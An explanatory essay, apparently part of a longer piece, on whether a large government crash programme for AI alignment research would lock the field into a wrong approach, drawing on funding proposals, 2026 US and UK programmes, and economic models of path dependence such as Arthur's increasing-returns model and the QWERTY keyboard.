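# Would a crash government programme for AI safety lock in the wrong approach?

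## What would a crash programme for AI safety be, and what might it lock in?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers or users intend, and the term also covers research on that problem. The UK government's *The Alignment Project*, a notice for grant applicants, describes the aim as ensuring that powerful systems "reliably act as we intend them to, without unintended or harmful behaviours". The problem arises because a modern AI system's behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data, rather than from rules that developers write line by line. A system can pass every test its makers thought of and still behave in ways they did not intend once it is in use.

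Researchers take many approaches to AI safety, and four come up most often. In training on human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they rated highly. Interpretability researchers look inside a model for the structures that produce its behaviour, so they can check how it reaches an answer as well as the answer itself. In supervision of AI by AI, developers use some models to check, criticise or monitor others on work that people are too slow or too inexpert to judge. Formal theorists try to define safe behaviour mathematically and to prove that a system keeps to it.

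Each of these is an approach, meaning a way of working on a problem with its own methods, tools and specialists. A developer can combine these approaches by training a model on human feedback, using a second model to monitor it, and inspecting the internals of both. If the field did settle on one approach, the others would probably survive on a few per cent of the money, so the narrowing would be harder to notice than in a contest between two incompatible machines.

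Some people want governments to fund alignment research at the scale and pace of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The long-standing worry about such a programme is that its managers would have to pick an approach before anyone knew which was right, and that the money, careers and equipment invested in it would then keep the field committed to that approach.

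### Size, urgency, central direction, state money

A crash programme is a large, urgent, centrally directed research effort paid for by a government. These four features can occur separately, though people tend to treat them as a package because the Manhattan Project had them all. For example, a government can spend enormous sums on research slowly, through independent grants, and a private foundation can be in a great hurry. Whether each feature could cause lock-in is therefore a separate question. Lock-in is a state in which one approach keeps winning because of its lead, and small incentives no longer change the choice.

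A programme's size matters mostly after it has chosen an approach. A large budget pays for training people in a method, buying equipment that suits it and publishing many results, which makes the next project of the same kind cheaper and easier to defend. But a large budget can also fund several approaches at once, which a small one cannot. Whether more money narrows or widens a field depends on who spends it and how.

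Urgency is the most likely cause of a premature choice. The natural way to choose between approaches is an informative test, which costs little compared with full development and shows whether an approach will work. Such tests take time, and a director with a deadline has a reason to skip them. A deadline also favours whichever approach is most advanced when the programme starts, which may not be the one that would have progressed furthest by the end.

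Under central direction, one person's mistake can become the whole field's. If fifty funders choose separately, most of them have to make the same mistake before the field converges on it (this does happen, since funders read the same papers and talk to each other). But a single director can also order parallel approaches, funding several routes to one goal until evidence shows which work better, as the managers of the Manhattan Project did with methods of producing bomb fuel.

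State funding on its own is probably the weakest of the four causes of lock-in. It mainly makes an approach harder to abandon, because contractors, laboratories and legislators acquire a stake in a public programme and no competitor can put it out of business. For alignment, state funding might even help keep the field broad, because companies have reason to prefer safety research that helps them sell a product, and a government can fund other work.

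The danger, then, is urgency combined with central direction, and a programme's size makes the result hard to undo. Any proposal can be examined for who would choose between approaches, when, and on what evidence.

### What people have proposed

Samuel Hammond made the best-known case for a crash programme in a Politico essay in May 2023. He expanded it a week later in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where he works. He wanted a crash programme because forecasters had come to expect a system that could match a typical college-educated person at most tasks by 2026, and he thought the ordinary channels of government were far too slow for that.

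Hammond gave the project five functions. Officials would bring together the heads of the top AI companies, who would disclose their plans in confidence and develop shared safety protocols. The government would build highly secure data centres with no connection to outside networks. The companies would have to collaborate on alignment research and train and test risky models inside secure facilities. Outside scientists could study the insides of large models. The government would also gain a platform to train models for its own needs. Hammond also sketched three tiers of risk, modelled on those for biological laboratories: ordinary commercial work would continue undisturbed, somewhat more powerful models would need confidential disclosure and outside audits, and the largest training runs could happen only in government data centres.

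This is a crash programme on all four counts. Project officials in the Department of Energy or another civilian agency would oversee a joint venture that the companies could not decline to join. Hammond compared the original Manhattan Project's cost, $24 billion in 2023 dollars, with an upper estimate of $200 million for training GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. He thought several billion dollars would buy an early look at what was coming.

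He was less definite about the choice of approach, which matters most for lock-in. Much of the computing capacity outside the secret sites would serve as "a jobs program for mechanistic interpretability research", which traces a model's computations part by part. But he also wanted researchers to train badly behaved models on purpose to study how they fail, and he left open whether the money would flow through competitions, agency projects or small dedicated organisations. Existing alignment groups would have a large say in the priorities, or would run the project outright. Their involvement is a sensible protection against officials who do not know the field, but it is also the most likely way for whatever those groups already do to become the national plan.

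Hammond's own evidence shows that the research was at an early stage. OpenAI had just used GPT-4 to write explanations for the neurons (the small computing units) of its much older model GPT-2. Only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons got an explanation that covered 80 per cent or more of what the neuron did. Hammond added that it was unclear whether single neurons have separate meanings at all, since the most interesting ones tend to mix several functions. A programme that hired several hundred people that summer to label neurons would have built skills and software around a unit of analysis that its own advocate doubted. So a programme can lock in what researchers measure within an approach, as well as which approach they take.

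A year earlier, van Merwijk (2022) described a rather different scenario in *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, and said he was not arguing that it was likely or desirable. In it, leading scientists take the danger seriously only when some laboratory is within months or years of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. A project then starts with tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and dozens of the best AI scientists. Its task is to build AGI itself, with an explicit understanding of how to make it safe.

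For this to work, van Merwijk supposed, the project would need to begin with "a fairly constrained set of concepts, theories and tools" that gives a broad roadmap. He thought no adequate roadmap existed in 2022. He also doubted that even 40 well-financed and highly motivated top scientists could solve the problem within a few years, partly because conceptual work is hard to divide among many people. In the comments on his post, he agreed that the theory of the atomic bomb was much further along when the Manhattan Project began. He therefore advised doing two kinds of research beforehand. One would make the case for the danger clearer, so that top scientists would join and agree on what the problem was. The other would help the field converge on an approach that a large effort could refine and scale quickly.

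This plan requires the field to agree on an approach before the crash programme begins, whereas the usual worry is that the programme itself would cause that agreement. The risk of a wrong choice therefore moves to the years before the funding, when a small field with few resources and no deadline settles on a roadmap. That may well be safer, but it depends on whether researchers can tell a good approach from a bad one on a small budget. If they can't, the billions spent later would scale up the early guess.

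*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible international bodies, including an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion experiment. The project would recruit the best people in AI and AI safety to work together, with a great deal of computing power, its own engineers and access to the leading developers' models. The case for it is the standard public goods argument that everyone benefits from safety research, so each party pays for too little of it. The project would be large and collective, but less urgent than a full crash programme, with no emergency timetable. It need not be an intergovernmental body, and the paper gives no budget for it.

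They explored the idea without endorsing it, and saw two main difficulties. One is that the project might pull safety researchers away from the companies that build the most advanced models, when being close to that work may be what makes the research useful. Dual appointments might help. The other is that developers would hesitate to give access to their most valuable models to outsiders who could copy them, and copies could spread dangerous technology.

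The access to models that the paper discusses could affect which approaches get locked in. Researchers can develop evaluations of a model, or attack it to find weaknesses, through the same kind of interface that customers use. Mechanistic interpretability needs the model's internal parameters, though perhaps not those of the newest models. A cautious access agreement would therefore make some approaches easy and others nearly impossible. The lawyers and security staff who negotiate that agreement could end up favouring some approaches even if no scientist had compared them.

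These three proposals differ from calls for a government to build advanced AI sooner. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in November 2024 that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI before China does. The distinction is blurry, since Hammond wanted the government to train models far beyond what private companies could afford, and van Merwijk's project would build AGI outright. But Hammond's purpose was to learn what such models can do years before private companies build them, and to have a sound basis for stopping if the findings were bad. The purpose matters because managers judge approaches against it. In a race, they would favour the alignment method that delays the system least, and that is a poor guide to which method works.

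### What governments pay for in December 2026

US officials have likened the Genesis Mission to both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Moon landings, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*, but it is not an AI safety programme. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research. In July 2026 the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) set out commitments from more than 15 federal agencies and listed 18 challenges, which include childhood cancer, the electricity grid, quantum computers and the design of nuclear weapon components, but not alignment.

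The headline figure is a total of agency commitments. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that the money will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other existing agencies, while overall federal research funding is set to fall in 2027. The Defense Department has the largest share specified so far. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) put the department's planned contribution at over $200 million for fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion for fiscal 2027.

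The 278 projects that the Department of Energy selected in July answered a $293 million call, which the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026) had opened in March. Dividing five billion dollars by 278 would therefore overstate their average funding. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations 4, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million project on nuclear energy, though selection only opens negotiations over an award. Genesis comes close to a crash programme in its size and national direction, but it is a programme for using AI, and its managers will not be choosing between ways of making AI safe.

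The Super Intelligence Force sounds more like a crash programme for AI safety. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) described it in October as a task force to coordinate federal work on AI, which the administration now calls "super intelligence". It reports to the President and his chief of staff. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reported that at the first official meeting, on 15 October, members adopted a charter and agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". One of the vice chairs will build a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents.

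None of these tasks is to fund alignment research. The Force's leadership also does not favour giving such research more time. Riley reports in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (2026) that Clayton has said "the risk of not being first is high" and has rejected a coordinated slowdown. If the Force does call for federal alignment funding, the obvious place to do so is the report's section on model control, and the 120 days run out in February 2027.

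A small centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, evaluates AI models. When a Republican congressman asked in a House hearing whether the centre had the funding to do its job, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that the evaluation work would benefit from more resources, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Lays Out ‘Golden Age’ AI Vision for American Science*. He also said it is hard to recruit AI experts into government, a problem any larger programme would face too.

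Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, funds alignment research specifically through its Alignment Project, which began as a £15 million fund. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and chose 60, in fields that include mathematics, learning theory and economics. Individual grants are up to £1 million.

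This is close to the opposite of a crash programme. Reviewers chose proposals one by one, on criteria that included feasibility and originality, and the funded work spans disciplines. The programme is also tiny, at £27 million (about $36 million), less than one per cent of the Genesis commitments. It has no steady flow of funding. The February announcement promised a second round, but the application page, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, later stated that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though the institute expects to run other academic grants.

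In October the British government said it would put an additional £120 million into the institute as a whole. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the package to recent security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. How much of the money will reach alignment researchers is unclear. A separate state funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), backs a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on category theory (a branch of abstract mathematics) and formal verification, the use of proof to show that a system meets a specification. So the British state already funds one programme concentrated on a formal approach alongside a portfolio spread across many approaches, and neither looks big enough to set the direction of the whole field.

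None of these American or British programmes is a crash programme for alignment. There is no record of one to examine, so arguments for or against one have to rest on theory, the history of other fields and the current state of alignment research.

### Three claims inside one worry

Lock-in here means getting stuck with one research approach. Philosophers who write about the long-term future, including William MacAskill, use the same word for something much larger, a future in which AI allows one set of values or one regime to entrench itself for a very long time. We can learn little about that kind of lock-in from how engineers get stuck with a reactor design or a piece of software, and arguments about permanent dictatorship are little help in deciding how to fund interpretability.

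Even in the narrow sense, the worry contains three claims, and people often use evidence for one to support another. The *convergence* claim is that the programme ends up putting nearly all its money, people and equipment into one approach. The *inferiority* claim is that this approach is worse than a rival would have been, given equal development. The *costly exit* claim is that by the time the problems are apparent, switching to the rival is so expensive or slow that the field never switches, or switches too late.

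Inferior lock-in, the outcome that people fear, occurs only if a programme converges on one approach, that approach is worse than an available alternative, and the programme can't easily leave it. A programme that converges on the best available approach has succeeded, however hard the approach would be to leave. One that converges on a bad approach but can easily leave it loses some money and a few years. Showing that crash programmes tend to converge therefore establishes only one of the three conditions.

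Suppose approach A has received $10 billion and catches 60 per cent of dangerous behaviour in trials. Approach B has received $100 million and catches 30 per cent, but would catch 90 per cent with $10 billion. A manager can see that A performs better today and can estimate the cost of switching, but cannot see B's potential because nobody has spent the money to test it. Giving the next grant to A is therefore reasonable on the available evidence. That evidence would look the same if B were going to stall at 40 per cent.

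This is why inferiority is the hardest of the three claims to establish, before the choice or after it. The four features of a crash programme also bear on it least directly. Urgency and central direction make convergence more likely, and size makes the chosen approach harder to abandon, but nothing about a crash programme makes its managers prefer worse approaches. Urgency does leave them with less evidence, so a good choice depends more on luck.

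In alignment, lock-in could do its damage even if the field eventually found a way out. Hammond and van Merwijk both wrote on the assumption that very powerful AI might be only a few years away. If that is right, a field that spends five years on the wrong approach and then corrects itself may be no better off than one that never does, because the systems it was meant to make safe will already be in use.

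## How can an early lead fix the choice of a technology?

Economists first worked out how sensible people can get stuck with a worse technology by looking at machines and standards. Most economic theory assumed diminishing returns, in which each use of something makes the next use less attractive. For example, engineers dam the best rivers first, so hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as it spreads, and other sources of power keep part of the market. Under increasing returns, an approach becomes more attractive as more people use it, because earlier users have improved it, written manuals for it or trained other people in it. A small early lead can then grow until no rival can catch up.

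Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers have no preference between the left and right sides of the road. If slightly more of them happen to start on the left, newcomers have a good reason to join them, and soon everyone drives on the left. The island would predictably settle on one side, but nobody could predict which, since a dog running into the road on the first morning might decide it. Afterwards, paying a few drivers to change sides would only cause accidents.

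The island example doesn't show how big a lead has to be before it becomes permanent, or how long that takes. Arthur answered both questions with a small mathematical model.

### Two technologies and two types of adopter

Two technologies, A and B, do the same job. A long line of people own an obsolete machine, and when a machine breaks down its owner must choose A or B and keep it. Half the people are R-types, who start with a preference for A, and half are S-types, who start with a preference for B. Each person's payoff depends on that initial preference and on how many people have already chosen the technology:

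| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| S-type | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

Here nA and nB are the numbers of earlier adopters of A and B, and r and s are the amounts each earlier adoption adds to the returns for R-types and S-types respectively. Both r and s are positive under increasing returns. At the start, R-types prefer A (aR > bR) and S-types prefer B (bS > aS).

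An outside observer knows all these payoffs but does not know the order in which the old machines will break down. To the observer, the next person in line is equally likely to be an R or an S. Arthur's term "small events" refers to this unknown order. Small events are facts too detailed for the observer's model to include, whether or not they are accidents or mistakes.

Each type's choice depends only on A's lead, d = nA − nB. An S-type gives up B for A once aS + s·nA exceeds bS + s·nB, which happens when d is greater than (bS − aS)/s. Similarly, an R-type gives up A once B's lead is greater than (aR − bR)/r. Between these two thresholds everyone follows their initial preference, so the lead follows a random walk, going up or down by one with equal probability. Beyond either threshold both types choose whichever technology is ahead, so its lead grows with every choice and the walk cannot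 return. Such thresholds are called absorbing barriers.

Suppose R-type adopters value technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, S-type adopters value A at 8 and B at 10, and each adoption of a technology adds 0.5 to that technology's value.

| A's lead | R-type's gain from A over B | S-type's gain from A over B | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.5 | −4.5 | Both choose B |
| 0 | +2 | −2 | R chooses A, S chooses B |
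| +4 | +4 | 0 | R chooses A, S is indifferent and stays with B |
| +5 | +4.5 | +0.5 | Both choose A |

Once either technology leads by 5, everyone chooses it. To find how long this takes, let T(d) be the average number of further choices needed when the lead is d. Each choice moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability, so T(d) = 1 + ½T(d+1) + ½T(d−1), and T is zero when either side leads by 5. The solution is T(d) = 25 − d². From an even start, the contest therefore lasts 25 choices on average. The length varies widely, with a standard deviation of 20 choices. One time in sixteen, the first five adopters are all of the same type and the contest ends after five choices.

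Lock-in takes much longer when the feedback is weaker. Puffert, an economic historian, reproduces the figures that Arthur used in a later version of the model, with the same starting values but only 0.1 added per adoption. The lead then has to exceed 20 before everyone chooses the leading technology, which takes 441 choices on average. Feedback a fifth as strong makes lock-in take nearly eighteen times as long, because the time grows with the square of the lead required. In a field with weak increasing returns, lock-in may take so long that something else determines the outcome first.

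### What follows from the barriers

One of Arthur's four conclusions is that nobody can predict the winner. An observer can be certain that one technology will take the whole market, but from an even start each has a 50 per cent chance. In the example, when A leads by d adopters, its chance of winning is (5 + d)/10. The first adopter therefore moves the odds to 60–40, and a lead of three moves them to 80–20.

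With increasing returns, the outcome also depends on small events, such as whose machine broke down first. Economists call a process path-dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events in this way. Under diminishing returns, the same events would not affect the outcome. If each adoption subtracted 0.5 instead of adding it, people would move to the less popular technology whenever the other got too far ahead, and the market would end up evenly split whatever the order of arrival.

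After lock-in, small incentives have no effect. Suppose B leads by 20. An R-type gains 8 more from B than from A, and an S-type gains 12 more, so a subsidy of 7 for each person who chooses A would change nobody's mind. A subsidy of 9 or 10 would attract only R-types and restart the random contest. A subsidy of 13 would win over everybody, and after 25 more adoptions A would lead by 5 and the government could stop paying. Arthur thought that a government would find it very hard to keep two such technologies in balance, because a small subsidy does nothing and a large one drives out the current leader. The subsidy needed to change course also rises by 0.5 with each further adoption of B.

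The remaining conclusion, that the winner may be the worse technology for everyone, needs the extra assumption that the two technologies improve at different rates. In the example so far, neither outcome is worse overall, since R-types are better off if A wins and S-types are better off if B wins. Puffert gives Arthur's example of the case with different rates, in which all adopters are alike. A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 with every ten.

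The first person chooses A, because its payoff is 10 and B's is 4. That makes A slightly better for the second person, who also chooses it, and so on. B's payoff stays at 4 because nobody ever adopts it. With 30 adoptions each, the two payoffs would have been equal, and with 90 each, B's would have been 31 and A's 19. If everyone had chosen B from the start, their combined payoff would have been higher once more than 61 people had adopted it. The bad outcome doesn't depend on luck, so an observer could predict it with certainty.

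So increasing returns alone are enough to make users converge on one technology and to make it hard to abandon. They lead to an inferior technology only if it starts out better but improves more slowly than its rival, or if chance favours it early on.

Economists were slow to accept the argument. Arthur recalls in *Increasing Returns* that four leading journals rejected his paper over six years. It was published in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* and has more than 13,000 citations, according to Page in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*. Page credits Arthur's paper with showing that the usual view, that markets choose the best technology, holds only under certain conditions.

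### A government as one very large adopter

Each adopter in Arthur's model moves the lead by only one. Suppose that a government goes first and orders five units of A. The lead reaches the barrier immediately, and every later adopter chooses A. Without that order, the contest would have lasted 25 choices on average, and either technology could have won. The government may have had a good reason to buy A, such as a deadline that only A could meet, and no wish to decide for anyone else.

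A smaller order of three units would raise A's chance of winning to 80 per cent. If B already led by three, the government would need to order eight units of A to reach the barrier on A's side. The effect depends on the size of the order relative to the lead required, so a sum that is trivial in one market can be decisive in another. In a small research field, a crash programme of several billion dollars would be decisive.

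But the government could instead order five units of each. The lead would stay at zero, both technologies would be worth 2.5 more to everyone, and the contest would be as open as before. Whether a purchase closes the contest therefore depends on how unequal it is, not on the total spent. Even an equal purchase would not keep the contest open for ever, because the random walk would start again from zero and still reach a barrier after 25 choices on average. A government that wanted both technologies to survive would have to keep balancing them.

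Arthur gave governments cautious advice. Where officials clearly favour one technology, they should support it at the very start, when a small push is enough. Otherwise, they could pay people to try promising but unpopular technologies, since later users in his model have no way to reward the first person who tries one. But he warned that officials may find it hard to tell what a technology will eventually be worth, and that exploring many unknown paths is expensive.

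### The keyboard that stayed

The most famous case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard layout. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, described how it became universal. Economists still argue over whether it is worse than its rivals, but David's account of how it won is useful either way.

Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. When a typist struck keys on his machine in quick succession, the metal bars that carried the letters tended to clash and jam. The letters struck the underside of the paper, where the typist could not see them, so a jammed bar could print the same letter repeatedly before anyone noticed. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys by trial and error to reduce the jams. Mechanics at Remington, the arms maker that took over manufacture in 1873, finished the layout. They put all the letters of "type writer" in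 the top row, which let salesmen type the name quickly in front of customers.

This gave QWERTY only a tiny lead. Remington's typewriter business was close to bankruptcy in 1878, and the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Other inventors were building typewriters without the type bars that had caused the jams. Some of these machines used a layout called "Ideal", whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. The industry settled on QWERTY in the mid-1890s, even though the engineering reason for it was disappearing by then. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as an option.

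David's explanation is the arrival of touch typing in the late 1880s. Its teachers had designed the method for Remington's keyboard, and it brought together three conditions he considered essential to this kind of lock-in.

One reason an early lead can fix the choice of a technology is technical interrelatedness, meaning that the parts of a system have to fit each other. An office got much more value from a typewriter if it could hire typists who knew the layout. Puffert explains that the same is true of railways. Wheels have to fit the track, and a railway almost never replaces all its track and trains at once, so each new part has to match the old ones. George Stephenson took his track width from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle, and more than half of the world's railways still use it.

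QWERTY also benefited from economies of scale. The more QWERTY machines offices owned, the more sense it made to learn QWERTY, and the more typists knew it, the cheaper it became to run an office with QWERTY machines. Employers had little reason to retrain their staff on another keyboard, because a typist could take the new skill to another job.

The last condition was that investment in typing skills was nearly irreversible. David noted that once makers could build typewriters whose bars didn't jam, they could change a keyboard cheaply, but retraining a typist was expensive. The makers therefore adapted their machines to the typists. In research, trained researchers are in the typists' position, and funders are closer to the manufacturers. A funder can move a budget in a year, while a researcher who has spent six years learning one approach will take much longer to become good at another.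 This gives funders a reason to keep funding whatever the available researchers know how to do.

David compared the process to drawing coloured balls from an urn. After each draw, someone puts the ball back and adds another of the same colour, so a colour that comes up early becomes more likely to come up again. In the simplest version, no colour takes over. If the urn starts with one red and one white ball, the share of red settles at some fraction, and every fraction is equally likely. One colour takes over only when the feedback is stronger, so that a colour with 60 per cent of the balls has more than a 60 per cent chance of the next draw. If research funders gave each approach money in proportion to its past share, the early shares would tend to persist and the small approaches would survive, but if funders always backed the front-runner, they would eliminate the small approaches.

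Expectations can also fix the choice. David thought that one system might win merely because buyers expected it to, and Arthur found that rational expectations about what later adopters will choose can make lock-in worse. A government could shape expectations before it spent anything. If it announced a ten-year programme built around one approach, doctoral students choosing a subject that autumn would probably take that into account.

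### Narrow windows and blind giants

In work from the 1980s, David applied this theory to governments. He used the term "narrow window" for the short period in which a modest intervention can still change the outcome. He called public agencies "blind giants" because they have the most power to steer a technology when they know the least about it.

In Arthur's model, an order of five units at the start settles the outcome, but nobody has yet used either technology for long. By the time B leads by 20 units, there is plenty of experience with B, but an order for A would have to be 25 units to settle the contest in A's favour. Even then, the market has produced very little evidence about A.

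Better officials would not remove the problem. *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (David, 2000) points out that the people who made the decisive early choices generally acted deliberately and for sensible commercial reasons. They did not foresee what others would later build around those choices. Remington's engineers did not foresee touch-typing manuals, and the makers of early video recorders did not expect film rental shops to matter.

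David advised governments to try to delay commitments that would be hard to reverse until people know more about the consequences, and to help produce that knowledge. This was nearly the opposite of picking winners, which critics had assumed anyone who believed in path dependence must want governments to do. He accepted that waiting leaves people without a technology they could already be using. When to stop waiting depends on how fast useful information is arriving, so there is little reason to wait another year if people will learn little from it.

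In telecommunications, according to Cabral and Kretschmer, the European Commission wanted a common standard early, while the American regulator was content to let the market decide. The European approach makes fuller use of network effects, the benefits of everyone being on the same system, but the American one is more likely to produce a better standard. Which approach is better depends on how much users gain from having compatible systems today and how much the technology is still likely to improve.

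Delay also works only if no approach gets locked in meanwhile. Arthur's market reaches a barrier after 25 choices with no government involved, so an agency that waits for better evidence may find that others have already made the choice. If early alignment research has strong increasing returns, a government that withholds money leaves the decision to whoever is funding the field now. Waiting makes most sense when the government uses the time to fund tests of the approaches that are behind.

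### A planner who chooses well can still choose wrongly

In Arthur's market, each adopter considers only their own payoff. A central planner could do better by trying B a few times to benefit later adopters. In *Tortoises and Hares*, Cowan (1991) studied such a planner, who repeatedly chooses between technologies of unknown merit. He found that central control can raise the expected value of the whole sequence of choices, but one technology still comes to dominate, and it is not necessarily the best.

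The problem is a version of what mathematicians call the multi-armed bandit. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds, and can learn about a machine only by playing it. Each play may pay out money, and it also teaches the gambler about the odds. Ordinary adopters of a technology ignore the value of what their choice teaches, because that benefit goes to other people. Central control can help because a planner takes this benefit into account.

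Even so, a planner who values present results more than distant ones will not experiment for ever. After enough disappointing trials of one technology, the likely benefit of another trial no longer justifies running it, and the planner switches to the other technology. Sometimes the disappointing results were just bad luck, but once nobody uses the abandoned technology, no new results can correct the mistake.

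A simple example shows how likely this can be. Suppose a known approach to a problem succeeds in half of all projects. A new approach would succeed in 70 per cent, but the planner does not know that. The planner tries the new approach and drops it as soon as its failures outnumber its successes.

Let x be the probability that the planner ever drops the better approach. The first project fails with probability 0.3, and the planner drops the approach at once. It succeeds with probability 0.7, and the approach then has to fall two steps, from one net success to one net failure. The chance of falling each step is x, so the chance of falling both is x². This gives x = 0.3 + 0.7x², which has the solutions 1 and 3/7. Successes are more common than failures, so the approach has some chance of staying ahead for good, which rules out 1. The planner therefore wrongly drops the better approach about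 43 per cent of the time, and in seven out of ten of those cases does so after the first project.

The planner can greatly reduce the chance of a wrong rejection by tolerating one or two more net failures. One more lowers it to (3/7)², or 18 per cent, and two more lower it to (3/7)³, or 8 per cent.

Patience loses some successes if the new approach is in fact worse. Suppose it would succeed only 30 per cent of the time. Each extra net failure that the planner tolerates then adds 2.5 projects on average before the planner drops it, which wastes about half a success compared with using the known approach. If the new approach is the good one and 100 projects remain, dropping it loses about 20 successes. Tolerating one more net failure lowers the chance of that loss by nearly 25 percentage points, which saves about five successes on average. Patience is therefore worthwhile in a long programme,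 provided that a single project is small compared with everything that will follow it.

With only one or two projects left, however, a planner who began by thinking the 70 per cent and 30 per cent cases equally likely should give up on the new approach after one net failure. The odds would then be seven to three that it is the bad one, and too few projects would remain to make further testing worthwhile. A short deadline can therefore lead to a wrong choice even when the director reasons correctly, because the approach may be good and the result unlucky.

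This rule is much cruder than the optimal choice Cowan's planner makes, because it ignores how many projects remain and what the planner believed at the start. The 43 per cent figure therefore applies to this rule, not to Cowan's result. In both cases, the planner stops collecting evidence on the approach that looks worse. The example also makes learning easier than it would be in alignment, because every project clearly succeeds or fails. Alignment researchers often can't tell whether a method has worked, so a planner would need more trials to reach the same level of confidence.

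### Which assumptions a research programme breaks

Arthur deliberately kept his model simple, and a research programme would violate several of its assumptions. Some of these differences make lock-in less likely than in the model, and others make it more likely.

Each adopter in the model takes one technology and keeps it, whereas a research director can fund several approaches at once and change their shares every year. This is probably the most important difference, and it favours a crash programme. Keeping a second approach alive still costs money, because somebody has to pay its specialists and maintain its equipment. A director under pressure to show results will be tempted to save that money.

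In the model, returns also keep rising without limit. Arthur noted that if the gains from experience run out, both technologies can survive. Suppose that in the example above the gains stop once a technology is worth 1.5 more than at the start. No lead can then overcome an initial preference of 2, and neither type ever switches. Research may well behave like this, because results in an approach get harder to find after the easy ones, and researchers who want to make a name have some reason to choose a less crowded one. But shared software, large datasets and a supply of trained people can keep making an approach easier to work on for a long time.

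In the basic model, adopting A does nothing for B, but research results spill over from one approach to another. A better way to look inside a model, for example, could also improve the systems that monitor it. Suppose that each adoption adds 0.5 to the chosen technology and 0.3 to the other one. The chosen technology then gains only 0.2 on its rival with each adoption, so a technology needs a lead of 11 adoptions before everyone follows, which takes 121 choices on average instead of 25. If work on one alignment approach helps the others a lot, a large investment in one of them is less dangerous to the rest.

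The adopters in the model know how much they would benefit from each technology today. Funders of alignment research do not know this about each approach, so they rely on reputation, published results and each other's opinions. This probably strengthens an early lead, because a popular approach looks good partly for being popular. *Invisible Hands Versus Invisible Advisors* (Greenstein, 1994) describes how bandwagons form in computing and telecommunications. Many potential users wait to see which standard will win, and a few early adopters make the choice for everybody, even though their needs may differ from those of later users. In a research field, the early adopters could be a handful of funders and the groups that already existed when the money arrived.

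In Arthur's model, the technologies have no owners, so nobody cuts prices or advertises to promote one. Alignment approaches have sponsors, including AI companies that develop their own methods. A sponsor may keep a promising approach going through its weak early years, which would help avoid a bad outcome, but it may also push the approach that suits its products. Greenstein found that competing sponsors sometimes make their systems incompatible so that customers will find it harder to leave.

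Finally, adopters in Arthur's model cannot put off their choice, because their old machine has broken. A research programme can usually run another year of tests first, which is very valuable in Cowan's problem. But if urgency forces the director to commit most of the budget by a fixed date, the programme comes much closer to Arthur's model, with one adopter large enough to reach the barrier alone.

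Greenstein's main complaint about this line of theory was that it treats lock-in as more absolute than it usually is. Engineers revise standards all the time, and some features of a system are easier to change than others. Research fields also change piece by piece. A group can keep its software and replace its methods, or apply old methods to a new question. The useful question about an actual field is therefore how much a change of direction would cost and how long it would take. Arthur's model can't help answer it, because nobody in the model can cross back over a barrier.

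## Do inferior technologies really stay locked in?

Outside Arthur's model, early leaders sometimes lose. Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in April 1975 and had the American home market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format in the summer of 1977, and within months VHS was outselling Beta. Video recorders have increasing returns because people want to swap and rent tapes that fit their machines, so Sony's head start should have been a large advantage.

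The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, attribute the reversal to playing time. Sony chose a paperback-sized cassette that held one hour of tape. JVC, which developed VHS, chose a larger one that held two hours, enough for a film. When RCA asked for a machine that could record a whole football game, JVC's parent company had a four-hour model working six weeks later. Sony kept lengthening its recording times, but the bigger cassette always held more. Puffert reports that other historians found manufacturers and distributors also joined VHS because they saw others joining. This bandwagon effect favoured the format that most buyers seem to have preferred anyway.

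Liebowitz and Margolis have argued since 1990 that markets rarely stay with a bad technology once somebody knows of a better one. If they are right, people who fear that a research programme will lock in the wrong approach need better evidence than the usual examples, such as the QWERTY keyboard.

### How much slower is QWERTY?

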